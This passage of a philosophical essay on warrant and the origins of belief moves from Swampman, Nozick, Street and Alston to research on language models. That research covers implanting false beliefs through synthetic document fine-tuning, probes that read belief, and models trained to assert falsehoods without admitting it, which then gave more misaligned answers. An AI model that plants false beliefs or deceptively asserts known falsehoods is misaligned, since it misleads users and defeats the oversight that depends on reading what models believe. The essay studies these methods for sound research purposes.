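The dispute is therefore about the beliefs Swampman forms next. A minute later, light from a real ball reaches his eyes and he forms a new belief in the ordinary way. Graham finds intuitions about this stage "wobbly" and suspects that the faculties would acquire their functions through the same regular contact with the world that produces warranted beliefs. Tolly notes that reliabilists could explain a delay in warrant without functions, by requiring a good track record as well as reliability. He also points out that if forming true beliefs itself benefits an organism, any reliable faculty provides that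 benefit, so requiring a benefit would add nothing to requiring reliability.

Graham also replies that Swampman may at first have no beliefs at all. He says most philosophers of mind agree with Davidson that a newly formed duplicate would have no thoughts with determinate content. On this view, Swampman needs time to interact with his surroundings before he can believe anything, and by then his faculties have functions. If so, he is never the counterexample Sosa wanted. But this reply makes history necessary for having beliefs, and leaves open whether warrant needs any further history. Boyce and Moon note that many philosophers do think Swampman would have beliefs, and they grant this assumption when arguing with those philosophers.

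### How much the origin matters

Suppose that Swampman can have beliefs, and an hour after the lightning he watches a red ball roll down a hill. Boyce and Moon would deny that he knows it is red, although an ordinary man beside him, who has the same eyes and is right just as often, does know. On their view, the origin of the faculties is essential to warrant. Graham could allow that Swampman knows if his faculties have already acquired the right function. A history is then still essential, but it can be short and need not include natural selection. If Swampman knows simply because his vision is reliable, as Tolly's argument suggests, the origin of his faculties is irrelevant to whether his belief is warranted.

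Even then, the origin can be evidence of reliability. Someone who hears that lightning has just assembled a pair of eyes from a dead tree should expect them to be useless, because almost no arrangement of the tree's molecules would be able to see. If they hear instead that the eyes belong to a species that has long hunted by sight, they have reason to expect them to work. In either case, they would no longer need to rely on the origin after watching the eyes' owner correctly name the colours of a few hundred balls.

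## A standard of correctness that does not depend on the process

An observer who wants to check whether Swampman names the colours of balls correctly has to know what colours the balls are. Swampman's answers can't settle that. If "correct" meant "whatever Swampman says", he would get full marks however he answered. A definition of warrant by process needs a similar outside standard, and the obvious repair is to add one:

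*A belief is warranted only if the process that produced it tends to produce correct beliefs, and coming from that process is not what makes a belief correct.*

The second part of this condition is *independent correctness*, and the first part is worthless without it. In the earlier example of one person's 1,000 judgments, 858 were true. If "correct" meant "produced by native faculties", all 1,000 would be correct, including the gambler's 50 wrong guesses about the coin. (The condition says "only if" because Ruth's lucky belief about her train came from good eyes and sound reasoning and still wasn't knowledge.)

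*Realists* about a subject hold that some facts about it don't depend on what anyone thinks. A modest realist holds this about the ordinary facts that make beliefs true or false. Whether the train is late, for example, doesn't depend on what Ruth's faculties lead her to believe. A stronger realist also holds that there are objective facts about *reasons*. On that view, a run of five tails is no reason to expect heads, even if everyone feels that it is.

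Suppose that in one village "noon" means when the church clock strikes twelve, so the clock can never be wrong about noon. In the next village "noon" means when the sun is highest, and the clock there may be twenty minutes off every day. The modest realist says that beliefs are like the second clock. The stronger realist adds that a villager who sees her clock disagree with the sun has a reason to trust it less, whether or not she thinks she does.

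Goldman's theory needs only the modest version, since reliability is a share of true beliefs. It can leave open what makes something a reason.

### A faculty that is wrong about nearly everything

Imagine a faculty that gets almost everything in its subject wrong, even when it is healthy and its owner thinks hard. A good definition should let us describe such a faculty, and it should deny warrant to the beliefs that come from it. Here is how the definitions so far do. (Goldman's theory and Graham's are about justification, so for them the last column concerns that.)

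| What the definition requires | Can such a faculty exist? | Does it deny warrant to the beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| An origin in natural selection | Yes | No |
| That selection favoured the faculty | Yes | No |
| Agreement with considered human intuition (Cohen, on reasoning) | No | No |
| Reliability (Goldman) | Yes | Yes |
| Good design aimed at truth (Plantinga) | Yes | Yes |
| A selected function of reliably producing true beliefs (Graham) | Yes | Yes, unless the faculty was reliable in the past |

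The first two definitions fail in a different way from Cohen's. They define warrant but not truth, so someone who accepts them can admit that an evolved faculty is nearly always wrong but must still call its beliefs warranted. On Cohen's view, a person can break the rules of reasoning, but the considered judgments of the whole species can't be wrong about those rules, because the rules don't exist independently of the judgments.

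A definition can pass the test and still be wrong. "A belief is warranted if and only if it is true" passes, but under it every lucky guess would be knowledge. The test also gives no reason to think that any human faculty is actually this bad.

### Nozick and Nagel on what seems obvious

If the truth doesn't depend on our faculties, we can ask why they should match it. Immanuel Kant answered that the objects we can know conform to the way our minds work. The philosopher Robert Nozick reversed this in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where he suggested that natural selection shaped reason to fit the world.

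According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick thinks that a reason has two parts. Wet pavements are a reason to believe that it has rained because the two are factually connected and because it *strikes* us that the one makes the other believable. If nobody could see the connection, the pavements might still be evidence of rain, but they would not be a reason for anyone to believe it had rained. Natural selection can explain why some connections strike us so forcefully. Creatures that found a dependable connection obvious would draw the conclusion faster than creatures that had to work it out, and so would be more likely to survive.

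Nozick's analogy is Euclidean geometry, the kind taught in schools, which seems self-evidently true of the space around us. Physicists have since found that space is not exactly Euclidean, but the difference is far too small to matter to an animal on Earth, and a brain that allowed for it would need more resources. *Evolution and Self Evidence* (Robinson, 1996) quotes Nozick as writing that "we can imagine Euclidean geometry's seeming self-evident as having been selected for". So a false belief can seem self-evident if it is close enough to the truth to be useful. Nozick treats several assumptions that philosophers have struggled to prove in the same way, including that the future will resemble the past, that other people have minds and that objects exist when nobody is looking.

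Nozick therefore distinguishes what seems obvious from what is true, and on his account a belief isn't correct just because it was selected. He reasons the same way about institutions such as slavery, which lasted a long time and so passed some evolutionary test, though this doesn't settle whether a society should keep it. According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, he also thinks that a belief may be reliable without being rational if it doesn't rest on reasons.

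Robinson doubts that selection could have favoured self-evidence. Selection acts on what animals do, and a cat that goes back to the hole where it once caught a mouse is acting as if the future will resemble the past. Believing the general principle as well would not improve its chances. Geometry is similar. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik taught rats three routes to food, each longer than the last, with the second route joining the first partway along. When the rats found the first route blocked before the junction, they tried the second. When the block was after the junction, where it closed both routes, they went straight to the third. It makes sense to say that these rats had a belief about whether the second route was open, but much less sense to say that they believed the diagonals of a rectangle are equal, let alone found it self-evident.

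Robinson draws here on a theory that beliefs are patterns in behaviour and don't cause it, which many philosophers would reject. The point about the rats doesn't depend on that theory. Selection can explain habits of expectation fairly directly, but general principles probably need language. How people's stated principles came to fit their habits is a further problem, which Robinson admits nobody has solved. This weakens the link between selection and the beliefs that Nozick wanted to explain.

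In *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Fear of Religion*, a chapter of *The Last Word*, Nagel (1997) is willing to accept Nozick's story as an explanation of how people became able to reason. But he thinks it can reassure us only if we have some independent basis for trusting reason.

Ruth reasons that if the app shows a delay, then the train is late; the app shows a delay; so the train is late. If someone asks why she draws that conclusion, she can only point to the premises. Answering that her ancestors survived by drawing similar conclusions would not help, because she would need to reason from that fact to any verdict on her inference, and scientists needed to reason to discover the fact. If the theory of evolution were someone's only ground for trusting logic, they would have no ground for trusting the theory. Nagel adds that he must be able to think that he follows the rules of logic because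 they are correct, and not merely because his brain makes him follow them.

Nozick would not deny much of this. He presents his account as part of science and grants that it can't justify reason from the outside. He and Nagel still differ over how far to trust an argument whose content seems compelling. Nagel thinks we cannot stand back from the simplest logic and treat our confidence in it as a mere fact about our psychology, since any attempt to do so would use that logic. That seems right for Ruth's inference, but it is less clear how much further the point extends. Euclid's geometry also seemed compelling because of its content, and for two thousand years the best minds in Europe took it to describe physical space. Nagel could reply that Euclid's theorems still follow from his axioms, and that the error was about whether the axioms fit the physical world. But the people who made that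 error couldn't tell from the inside that they had moved from claiming that the theorems follow to claiming that the axioms are true of physical space.

Nozick later became even more suspicious. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, in his last book, *Invariances*, he questions whether evolution could have given us a faculty that directly sees which general statements must be true. The column replies, much as Nagel does, that it is odd to give up what is self-evident for a speculative theory.

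### Whether reasons depend on us

All the tigers people have met so far ate meat, and we take this as a reason to believe that the next one will too. The philosopher Sharon Street (2009) begins from this example in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* and asks whether the facts about past tigers are a reason in themselves, or only because of our attitudes towards them. She answers that they are a reason only because of our attitudes.

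Street reached this view through ethics. She had argued earlier that natural selection shaped our values by what helped people to reproduce. *Explaining Value* describes the choice this leaves for people who believe in objective values. They can claim that selection tracked those values, which Street finds scientifically untenable, or admit that it didn't, in which case only a massive coincidence could have made our values the right ones. A course handout from Harvard University records the common response that the same argument would make reasons for *belief* depend on our attitudes, which would be crazy. Street accepted that consequence and set out to show that it isn't crazy.

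Street's argument about belief is a dilemma, which *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) sets out and then rejects. Suppose treating evidence as relevant is part of what it is to believe something, so that a person who paid no attention to signs of rain could hope or imagine that it was raining but not believe it. Then everyone who has beliefs already has the attitude that makes evidence count for her, and objective facts about reasons have nothing left to explain. If belief has no such built-in connection to evidence, the realist has to explain how evolved creatures came to follow the objective facts about reasons, and Street thinks no scientifically credible explanation exists.

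*Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* concludes that neither half of the dilemma is a serious problem for realists. On the first half, even if every believer treats evidence as a reason, it does not follow that it is a reason *because* they do. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues more generally that even if evolution has profoundly affected our judgments about what we ought to do, this mostly tells us nothing about what makes those judgments true.

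The second half is harder to answer. A realist can say that evidence is a reason for belief because it points to the truth, and that creatures who followed it survived because true beliefs are useful. But this assumes that pointing to the truth is what makes something a reason, and Street can ask where that assumption came from. A blog post, *moral lottery* (2011), imagines her comparing such realists to a lottery winner who insists that her ticket was always likelier to win than any other. It replies that lottery tickets have equal odds because a chance process picks the winner, and no such process decided what counts as a reason. This answers the comparison but doesn't explain how people came to know what counts as a reason.

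The same post describes the *counter-inductivist*, who expects the future to be unlike the past. After seeing a thousand tigers eat meat, he concludes that the next one will probably eat grass. He may apply this rule so consistently that nothing in his own outlook counts against it. A strong realist can still call him objectively irrational. But if reasons depend entirely on a person's own attitudes, it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

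According to *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Street's view is also internally inconsistent, because her claim that her theory of reasons for action is true from every possible point of view contradicts what she says about reasons for belief. She could remove the contradiction by giving up that claim.

This dispute matters less for warrant than it may seem to. Street's argument is about what makes facts about tigers reasons, and it doesn't make the tigers' diet depend on anyone's attitudes. If the next tiger the counter-inductivist meets eats meat, his belief that it eats grass is false. His way of forming beliefs is unreliable in any world much like this one, and on a theory such as Goldman's, we can reject his beliefs for that reason alone. We need the stronger realism only to add that he *ought* to have reasoned differently, even by standards he doesn't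 share.

### Judging beliefs by something other than truth

Stich's book *The Fragmentation of Reason* raises doubts about the modest version too, since he asks why anyone should want true beliefs. A brain state can be called true only under a scheme that assigns meanings to such states, and Stich points out that the scheme people normally use is one of many. A slightly different scheme would sort beliefs into "true" and "false" slightly differently, and he sees no reason to care about ours except that we inherited it. A true belief also isn't always good for the person who holds it. For example, a man who is right about when his flight leaves may catch a plane that crashes.

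Stich's alternative is a form of *pragmatism*, according to which we should judge ways of reasoning by how well they get people the things they value, such as health or happiness. This standard does not depend on origin, because a way of reasoning produced by selection that everyone finds natural can still make people ill and miserable.

As an account of warrant, though, pragmatism gives the wrong answer about the patient whose mind comforts her with the belief that she will recover. The belief may do her a lot of good, but she doesn't know that she will recover. Stich could reply that he never set out to capture the everyday notion of knowledge, which he regards as one more thing we happen to have inherited. A harder problem for him is that someone has to find out which ways of reasoning make people healthier. A researcher who wants to know whether patients with cheerful beliefs live longer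 needs true beliefs about how long they live. She could describe her results in one of Stich's alternative schemes, but only if it classified the same patients as dead as the usual scheme does.

In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations* (2012), Sinan Dogramaci asks why we have the word "irrational" when we could just call a belief false. Suppose the gambler bets on heads after five tails and wins. His belief was true, yet we criticize him. Dogramaci argues that this criticism pressures people to follow the same rules for forming beliefs. When everyone follows the same rules, each person can adopt other people's conclusions without repeating their work. Ruth can rely on what a colleague learned at the station because the colleague would have drawn the same conclusions from the departure board as she would.

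This explains well why people care about the rules someone follows and not only about his results. But adopting one another's conclusions is worthwhile only if the shared rules mostly lead to the truth, and agreeing that they do can't make them do so. In a village where everyone commits the gambler's fallacy, people could also adopt one another's conclusions, but they would be passing on useless predictions.

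### Colour and taste

In some subjects, human responses may help to make beliefs true. Many philosophers have thought that a tomato's being red just is its looking red to normal people in daylight. If so, colour vision partly sets the standard it has to meet. One person can be wrong about a tomato because she is colour-blind or looking at it under a yellow street lamp, but normal human vision in daylight can't be wrong about most colours. For beliefs of this kind, it would be impossible for the whole faculty to be mistaken.

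It would be dogmatic to rule this out by definition, so the condition of independent correctness should apply less strictly here. It should require only that no *particular* belief is true just because someone has formed it. A person can be wrong about whether most people see the tomato as red in daylight, and an observer testing Swampman could settle the question by asking fifty passers-by.

Redness could be defined by how human beings see at any given time or by how they *actually* see now. On the first definition, ripe tomatoes would stop being red if a virus made everyone colour-blind. Most people would rather say that the tomatoes stayed red but nobody could see it any longer, which fits the second definition. The infected population's vision would then be wrong about the colour of tomatoes, even though it was normal for them.

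There may be even less to be wrong about with taste. If one person finds coriander delicious and another finds it soapy, each seems to be right about how it tastes to them, and it is doubtful whether there is a further fact about how it tastes in itself. A belief about one's own liking hardly needs a reliable process. But someone who infers from the taste that the coriander has gone off is making a claim about the plant, and may be mistaken.

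These cases limit the repair, but they don't support the definition by origin. Human responses have a role in them because of what colour and taste are, and someone has to argue for such a role separately for each subject. No such argument is plausible for trains, tigers or coins.

### Checking our faculties with our faculties

An independent standard is of little use if nobody can tell whether a faculty meets it, and we can check only by using our own faculties. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend could check by looking, but she would also be relying on sight, as would anyone who looked at photographs from a camera. Astronomers worked out Neptune's position before anyone had knowingly seen it, but even a science that could predict where birds will be in the same way would rest on earlier observations.

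Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* draws the worrying conclusion that we can't have non-circular reasons to trust any of them.

The simplest argument for trusting perception uses its track record. Someone takes a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, checks which were true, finds that, say, 97 per cent were, and concludes that perception is reliable. Her argument is circular because she accepts its premises by relying on her senses to check the beliefs. This is subtler than assuming the conclusion as a premise, which she does not do.

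Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a belief formed by looking is justified unless there is a strong reason against it. The woman can then be justified in each premise without first having a justified belief that perception is reliable, and drawing her conclusion gives that general belief support it didn't have before. Requiring her to have the general belief first would lead to a regress. If seeing the goldfinch doesn't justify her until she also believes that seeing is reliable, it is arbitrary not to require a further belief that seeing *together with* that belief is reliable, and so on forever.

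The argument can't persuade someone who truly doubts her senses, because she won't accept the premises. It may still help someone who, roughly like Descartes, keeps trusting his senses while wondering whether he is entitled to trust them.

*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting arguments like this has worse consequences than Alston realized. For example, a man looks at a ball that looks red, believes that it is red, and notes that his eyes were accurate on this occasion. After a hundred balls he has recorded a perfect score, as he would have even with very bad eyes. If looking justifies his belief about each ball, Alston's reasoning seems to let him conclude that his eyes are excellent without having tested them.

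His test could not have failed. When he compares what he sees with what he sees, the two agree whether his eyes are good or poor, so their agreement is no evidence either way. Suppose he instead judges a distance by eye and then paces it out. He still relies on his own faculties, but this test can fail. Assume that people with good eyesight agree with the pacing nine times in ten, and people with poor eyesight three times in ten. If the trials are independent, the chance of five agreements in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, with good eyes, and 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, with poor ones. Five agreements are therefore 243 times as likely if his eyes are good.

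Pacing can still fail as a check. If he is dreaming, his eyes and his paces may agree and both be wrong. A check is better the fewer errors it shares with what it checks, which is why people who doubt what they see reach out and touch it.

Vlerick and Broadbent require only that the faculty could fail the test. This is not quite enough, because a useful test must also be one that bad methods are more likely to fail than good ones. A counter-inductivist, for example, expects the future to be unlike the past. When he finds that his predictions have nearly always been wrong, he concludes that they are about to start coming true. His method could have failed this test, but only if it had been successful, because he would then have expected it to start going wrong.

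Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses creatures of this kind in his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Asked why they keep using a method that has never worked, they answer that it has never worked *before*. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no argument that would persuade them, just as he has none that would persuade a rock. He doesn't think this means we should stop relying on experience. We have to examine our minds with the minds we have, he says, and the alternative is to examine them with something worse. But he denies that this circularity puts our basic methods beyond criticism. If relying on past experience began to fail, people could learn that from experience, whereas the creatures would treat each new failure of their method as a reason to keep using it.

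## True and false beliefs produced by the same AI training

People can examine their own faculties only by using them, but they can examine an AI model from outside. Researchers can train a model on a true claim, train it in the same way on a false one, and compare the results. If being produced by this training were enough to warrant a belief, the false belief would be warranted as well as the true one. This comparison is relevant only if models have beliefs.

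### Whether a language model believes anything

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model's reliable answers to questions such as what the capital of France is aren't enough to show that it knows the answers, and therefore believes them. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything. The researchers grant that a model's internal states represent the world, which others dispute, and ask what would make such a state a belief.

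Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is *supposed* to be true. Someone who falsely believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen, whereas nothing is wrong with merely imagining it. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states only to make it better at predicting text, and a simplified, false picture of the world might sometimes produce the best predictions. They argue that a model with pretraining alone may therefore have no beliefs. Post-training can change this, because people who rate answers can reward truthfulness, and truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for.

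This theory of belief resembles proper functionalism about warrant. It makes a state's origin relevant to whether it is a belief, but not to whether it is correct, since a false belief is still defective after post-training. Its way of separating beliefs from other states is open to question, though, because natural selection also favoured true beliefs only where they helped animals survive, and people still have beliefs. Pretraining may likewise favour accurate internal states because they help to predict text, and there would then be a similar case for counting those states as beliefs.

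A more practical doubt is that a model's answers may contradict each other. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete a rewording of it with "Hamburg". They adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to models.

| Knowledge as | What a model needs in order to know a claim |
|---|---|
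| True belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it, of everything that follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for it that people can at least partly interpret |
| Something basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it from a cause aimed only at truth |
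| Predictive success | The claim and the relevant claims that follow from it are probably true, and the model probably believes them |

The definition of knowledge as true belief is too strict if taken literally, because nobody believes everything that follows from her beliefs. The "knowledge bank" definition can be far too lax. Fierro and colleagues note that on an extreme reading a model knows whatever it outputs, which leaves no independent check on its answers. None of the five definitions requires a reliable process. Plantinga's idea of proper functioning is mentioned only in passing, as something that might bear on the difference between a model's recalling a fact and its guessing. A reliabilist could use that difference too, since recalling and guessing are probably different algorithms in Lyons's sense.

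Beliefs should also respond to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Helpful evidence raised the models' confidence. But when GPT-3.5 answered science questions with an unrelated passage in the prompt, its average stated confidence fell from 85 to 71 per cent. When the passage gave the right answer but reached it by guesswork or vague memory, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67 to 85 per cent while its confidence hardly changed.

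These failures may show only that the models believe things irrationally. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is *arational* because standards of rationality don't apply to it. The experiments below need only a minimal sense of belief, in which a model believes a claim to the extent that it uses, defends and internally represents it in the same way as claims it learned in ordinary training.

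### Twenty-four false claims

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers train an existing model further on invented documents that treat some claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Another model wrote documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

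One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. To test whether the model merely repeated this, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that its latest training had taught it something false and that it should answer from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from known examples how a model's internal activity differs between true and false statements.

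The model usually applied the false claims as if it knew them. It often defended them in debate, sometimes citing details from the invented documents. The probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. When the researchers put the false claims in Llama's instructions instead of training it on them, Llama used them in its work but often abandoned them when challenged.

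Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. Researchers trained one model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, rather than the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text containing it. Training worked better when the original model had found the false claim more probable. This resistance protects a model from falsehoods only where its existing beliefs are strong and true. A strong false belief would presumably be just as hard to correct.

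The experiment closest to the philosophical question used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues trained it on 20 false and 20 true claims by the same method, then looked for any consistent internal difference between true and false claims. They trained probes on all the subjects but one and tested them on the one left out. The subjects included 20 on which the model had received no extra training.

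| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probe identify such claims as false? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
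| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

So the same procedure can produce a true and a false belief in the same model, and the two can look alike to this kind of probe. Even where the probe found a difference, it doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieved the false claim. The invented documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probe was partly detecting those words.

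Reliabilists accept that a reliable process can produce some false beliefs, as good eyesight does. But fine-tuning on synthetic documents has no success rate of its own, because the share of true beliefs it produces depends on which claims the researchers choose. In this experiment they chose 20 true claims and 20 false ones, so the rate was 50 per cent if the AI came to believe them all. With 38 true claims and 2 false ones, it would have been 95 per cent.

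### When the errors agree with one another

These experiments may be misleading because the researchers chose the falsehoods and made all the documents agree. In ordinary pretraining, a model might learn true claims over false ones because true claims fit together better than errors do.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models he trained from scratch. His main data contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. He measured how a model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones his method could generate. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution a probability of exactly 50 per cent.

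When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison preferred the correct solution 59 per cent of the time. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when the solutions were equally long, so the model had no preference for the truth. The three smaller models had none even when the errors were random, though Krestnikov's measure probably understates what such small models learn. With a different false rule, the correct solution had a slight advantage, at 55.6 per cent, which he can't fully explain.

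The largest model in this comparison was about 800 times smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, so the figures may not hold for the models people use. But they suggest that training can filter out scattered mistakes and still preserve systematic ones. The gambler's fallacy is systematic in the village where everyone commits it, so a model trained only on the villagers' writings would probably learn it.

### Asserting and believing

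A model can also assert a false claim without fully believing it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) chose 12 recent events for which the model Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true account. For each event, they made matched training sets that differed only in whether the claim was true. To produce the false answers, they either instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, or described a world in which that outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions before training.

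All the models trained on false sets asserted the false claim. On a probe, however, some of those trained on answers from the bare instruction still ranked the truth higher, while most of those trained on answers from the described world ranked the falsehood higher. The probe seems to measure something real, because it also predicted how models answered unrelated questions. The more strongly a model still represented the truth while asserting the falsehood, the more often it gave *misaligned* answers, roughly harmful or deceptive ones, to those questions. For 11 of the 12 events, training on answers from the described world led to fewer misaligned answers than training on answers from the bare instruction.

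But internal measures don't always agree. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. These models wrote wrong answers, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the right option more probability. A probe, however, was worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones the more wrong the training answers had been. There may be no single fact about what such a model believes.

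Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document following its claim in the slot. They also included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the slot as a sign of falsehood. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on a false claim that was not in its training, without mentioning the prompt as its source, in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, up from 9 per cent before training. It abandoned the claim more easily when challenged than models trained on one particular claim did. But words such as "false" and "wrong" were no more prominent in its internal activity for a false claim in the slot than for a true one.

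The slot is an unusually clear example of a belief-forming process. By Lyons's standard, it is plausibly the same process whether the claim is true or false, at least for claims the model doesn't find absurd. Its reliability depends almost entirely on who fills in the slot. With the same training, nearly all the resulting beliefs will be true if a careful editor fills it in, and nearly all will be false if a liar does.

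### Describing the documents as well as the training

A defender of the origin-only definition could reply that "training" is too coarse a description. Natural selection builds human faculties, and people then get most of their beliefs from experience and from one another. Training gives a model both its faculties and its beliefs, so a full account of a belief's origin should include the documents the model learned it from. On this view, beliefs about baking have different origins if one model learned them from experienced bakers and another from invented textbooks.

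This is a fair point, and it leads to a better verdict on the implanted falsehoods. It can also explain what is wrong with some true beliefs. A model might believe a true claim because of made-up research. If whoever made up the research didn't care whether the claim was true, the model's position is like Ruth's with the frozen app. If researchers chose the claim because it was true, the belief has some connection to the fact, though the supporting details are still fictional.

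But the improvement depends on what the description includes. A list of who wrote each document, when and for what purpose is purely about origin, and it doesn't exclude the gambling villagers' writings, because the villagers are sincere and mean to inform their readers. To exclude those writings, the defender has to add that good documents come from people who tend to get the subject right, which makes the writers' record of accuracy part of the description.

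It also matters whether the model responds to the quality of its sources. Kim and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when the evidence in a prompt came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post. Slocum and colleagues found little sign of this in training. The implanted belief was unaffected by whether the documents cited real experts, invented ones or none. Even a notice at the top of each document, warning that the document was meant to make models believe something false, had little effect except on the most implausible claims. When the researchers asked, the model could recognize the warning and judge the documents untrustworthy.

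Goldman counted only what happens inside the believer as part of the process, so he might treat the model as blameless for its bad input, like a person in a vat. The warnings make that harder to accept, because under his condition about other available processes, the model's ability to recognize them would count against its belief. But it is doubtful that an ability that works when someone asks a question is available to the model during training.

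Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false beliefs when they trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to *pretend* that the false claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. This fits the distinction that Hofweber and colleagues draw between imagining and believing. But if the same instruction introduced a true claim, the model might fail to learn something it ought to believe. To use the instruction well, someone must already know which claims are false, and for the cake recipe that means finding out what happens to a cake at 450°F.

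## What AI training rewards, and when that is truth

Developers can't test every claim in their training data, so they train models on something easier to measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word or how highly people rate its answers, and hope that true beliefs will result. On Graham's account, natural selection gave human vision the function of reliably producing true beliefs. If training is enough like natural selection, it might also give a model's faculties a function, but that function might have little to do with truth.

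### Adjusting one model instead of comparing many

Most training uses *gradient descent*. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, here the internal numbers that training adjusts, not the psychological variables in Lyons's theory. At each step, the training program measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect that error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

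Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, which starts at 1, and its error is (w − 3)². The error starts at 4 with a slope of −4, so raising w will reduce it. Gradient descent with a step of one-tenth of the slope moves w to 1.4 and cuts the error to 2.56. A method more like natural selection would produce variants with values such as 0.8, 1 and 1.2, find that 1.2 has the smallest error, and copy it. When repeated, both methods bring w close to 3, but gradient descent does so without producing variants to compare.

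Some theories of function require competition among rivals. Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* places this competition "within a population". A single model that changes step by step isn't obviously a population, though its internal patterns might be. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) describes how AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to recognize pandas. Training tended to preserve combinations of parameters that made the network label pictures of pandas correctly. This seems similar to the brain keeping some neurons and pruning others, except that the pruned neurons existed, while most of the alternatives to AlexNet's final parameters never did.

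The difference between selection and gradient descent probably matters less than it seems. Selection was supposed to give traits functions because it explains why a trait exists by what the trait does. The training program makes each change because of how that change affects the error, so gradient descent allows the same kind of explanation. A strict reader of Garson could still insist that functions require selection among real competitors.

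Someone who thinks AI systems have functions could also defend that view without appealing to selection during training. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff responds to the objection that selection-based theories can't account for the functions of anything an individual newly learns, such as the concept of democracy. In Millikan's account of *derived* functions, a product can get its function from the mechanism that produced it. People give a training procedure its function, so a trained model could inherit a function from that procedure.

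AI development also involves some real selection. In one common form of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers also train many versions of a model and keep those with the best test results.

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals, because the system learns to produce outputs that lead to later rewards. He denies that AlexNet has goals, since its training only corrected its labels one picture at a time, but he accepts that its function is to classify images. Proper functionalism about warrant requires only functions, so it could apply to both kinds of training.

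### What raises a model's score

Here is how a false output can do as well as a true one in each of the main kinds of training.

| Kind of training | What raises the score | When a false output scores as well |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Giving a high probability to the word that comes next in a document | When the document contains the falsehood |
| Human ratings | Giving an answer that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly | When the raters miss the error or like the answer for some other reason |
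| Automatic checking | Matching an answer key or passing tests | When the key is wrong or the tests miss the fault |

If a document contains the false sentence "cakes bake at 450°F", a model trained to predict text scores as well for predicting it as for predicting the right temperature in a good cookbook. Mallory argues in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* that the lists of numbers one algorithm uses to represent words describe the contexts in which those words appear. If so, the list for "cake" could be accurate even if everything people wrote about cakes were false. Large language models do much more with text than this algorithm, so their internal states may also describe the world, but pretraining still scores them only on text.

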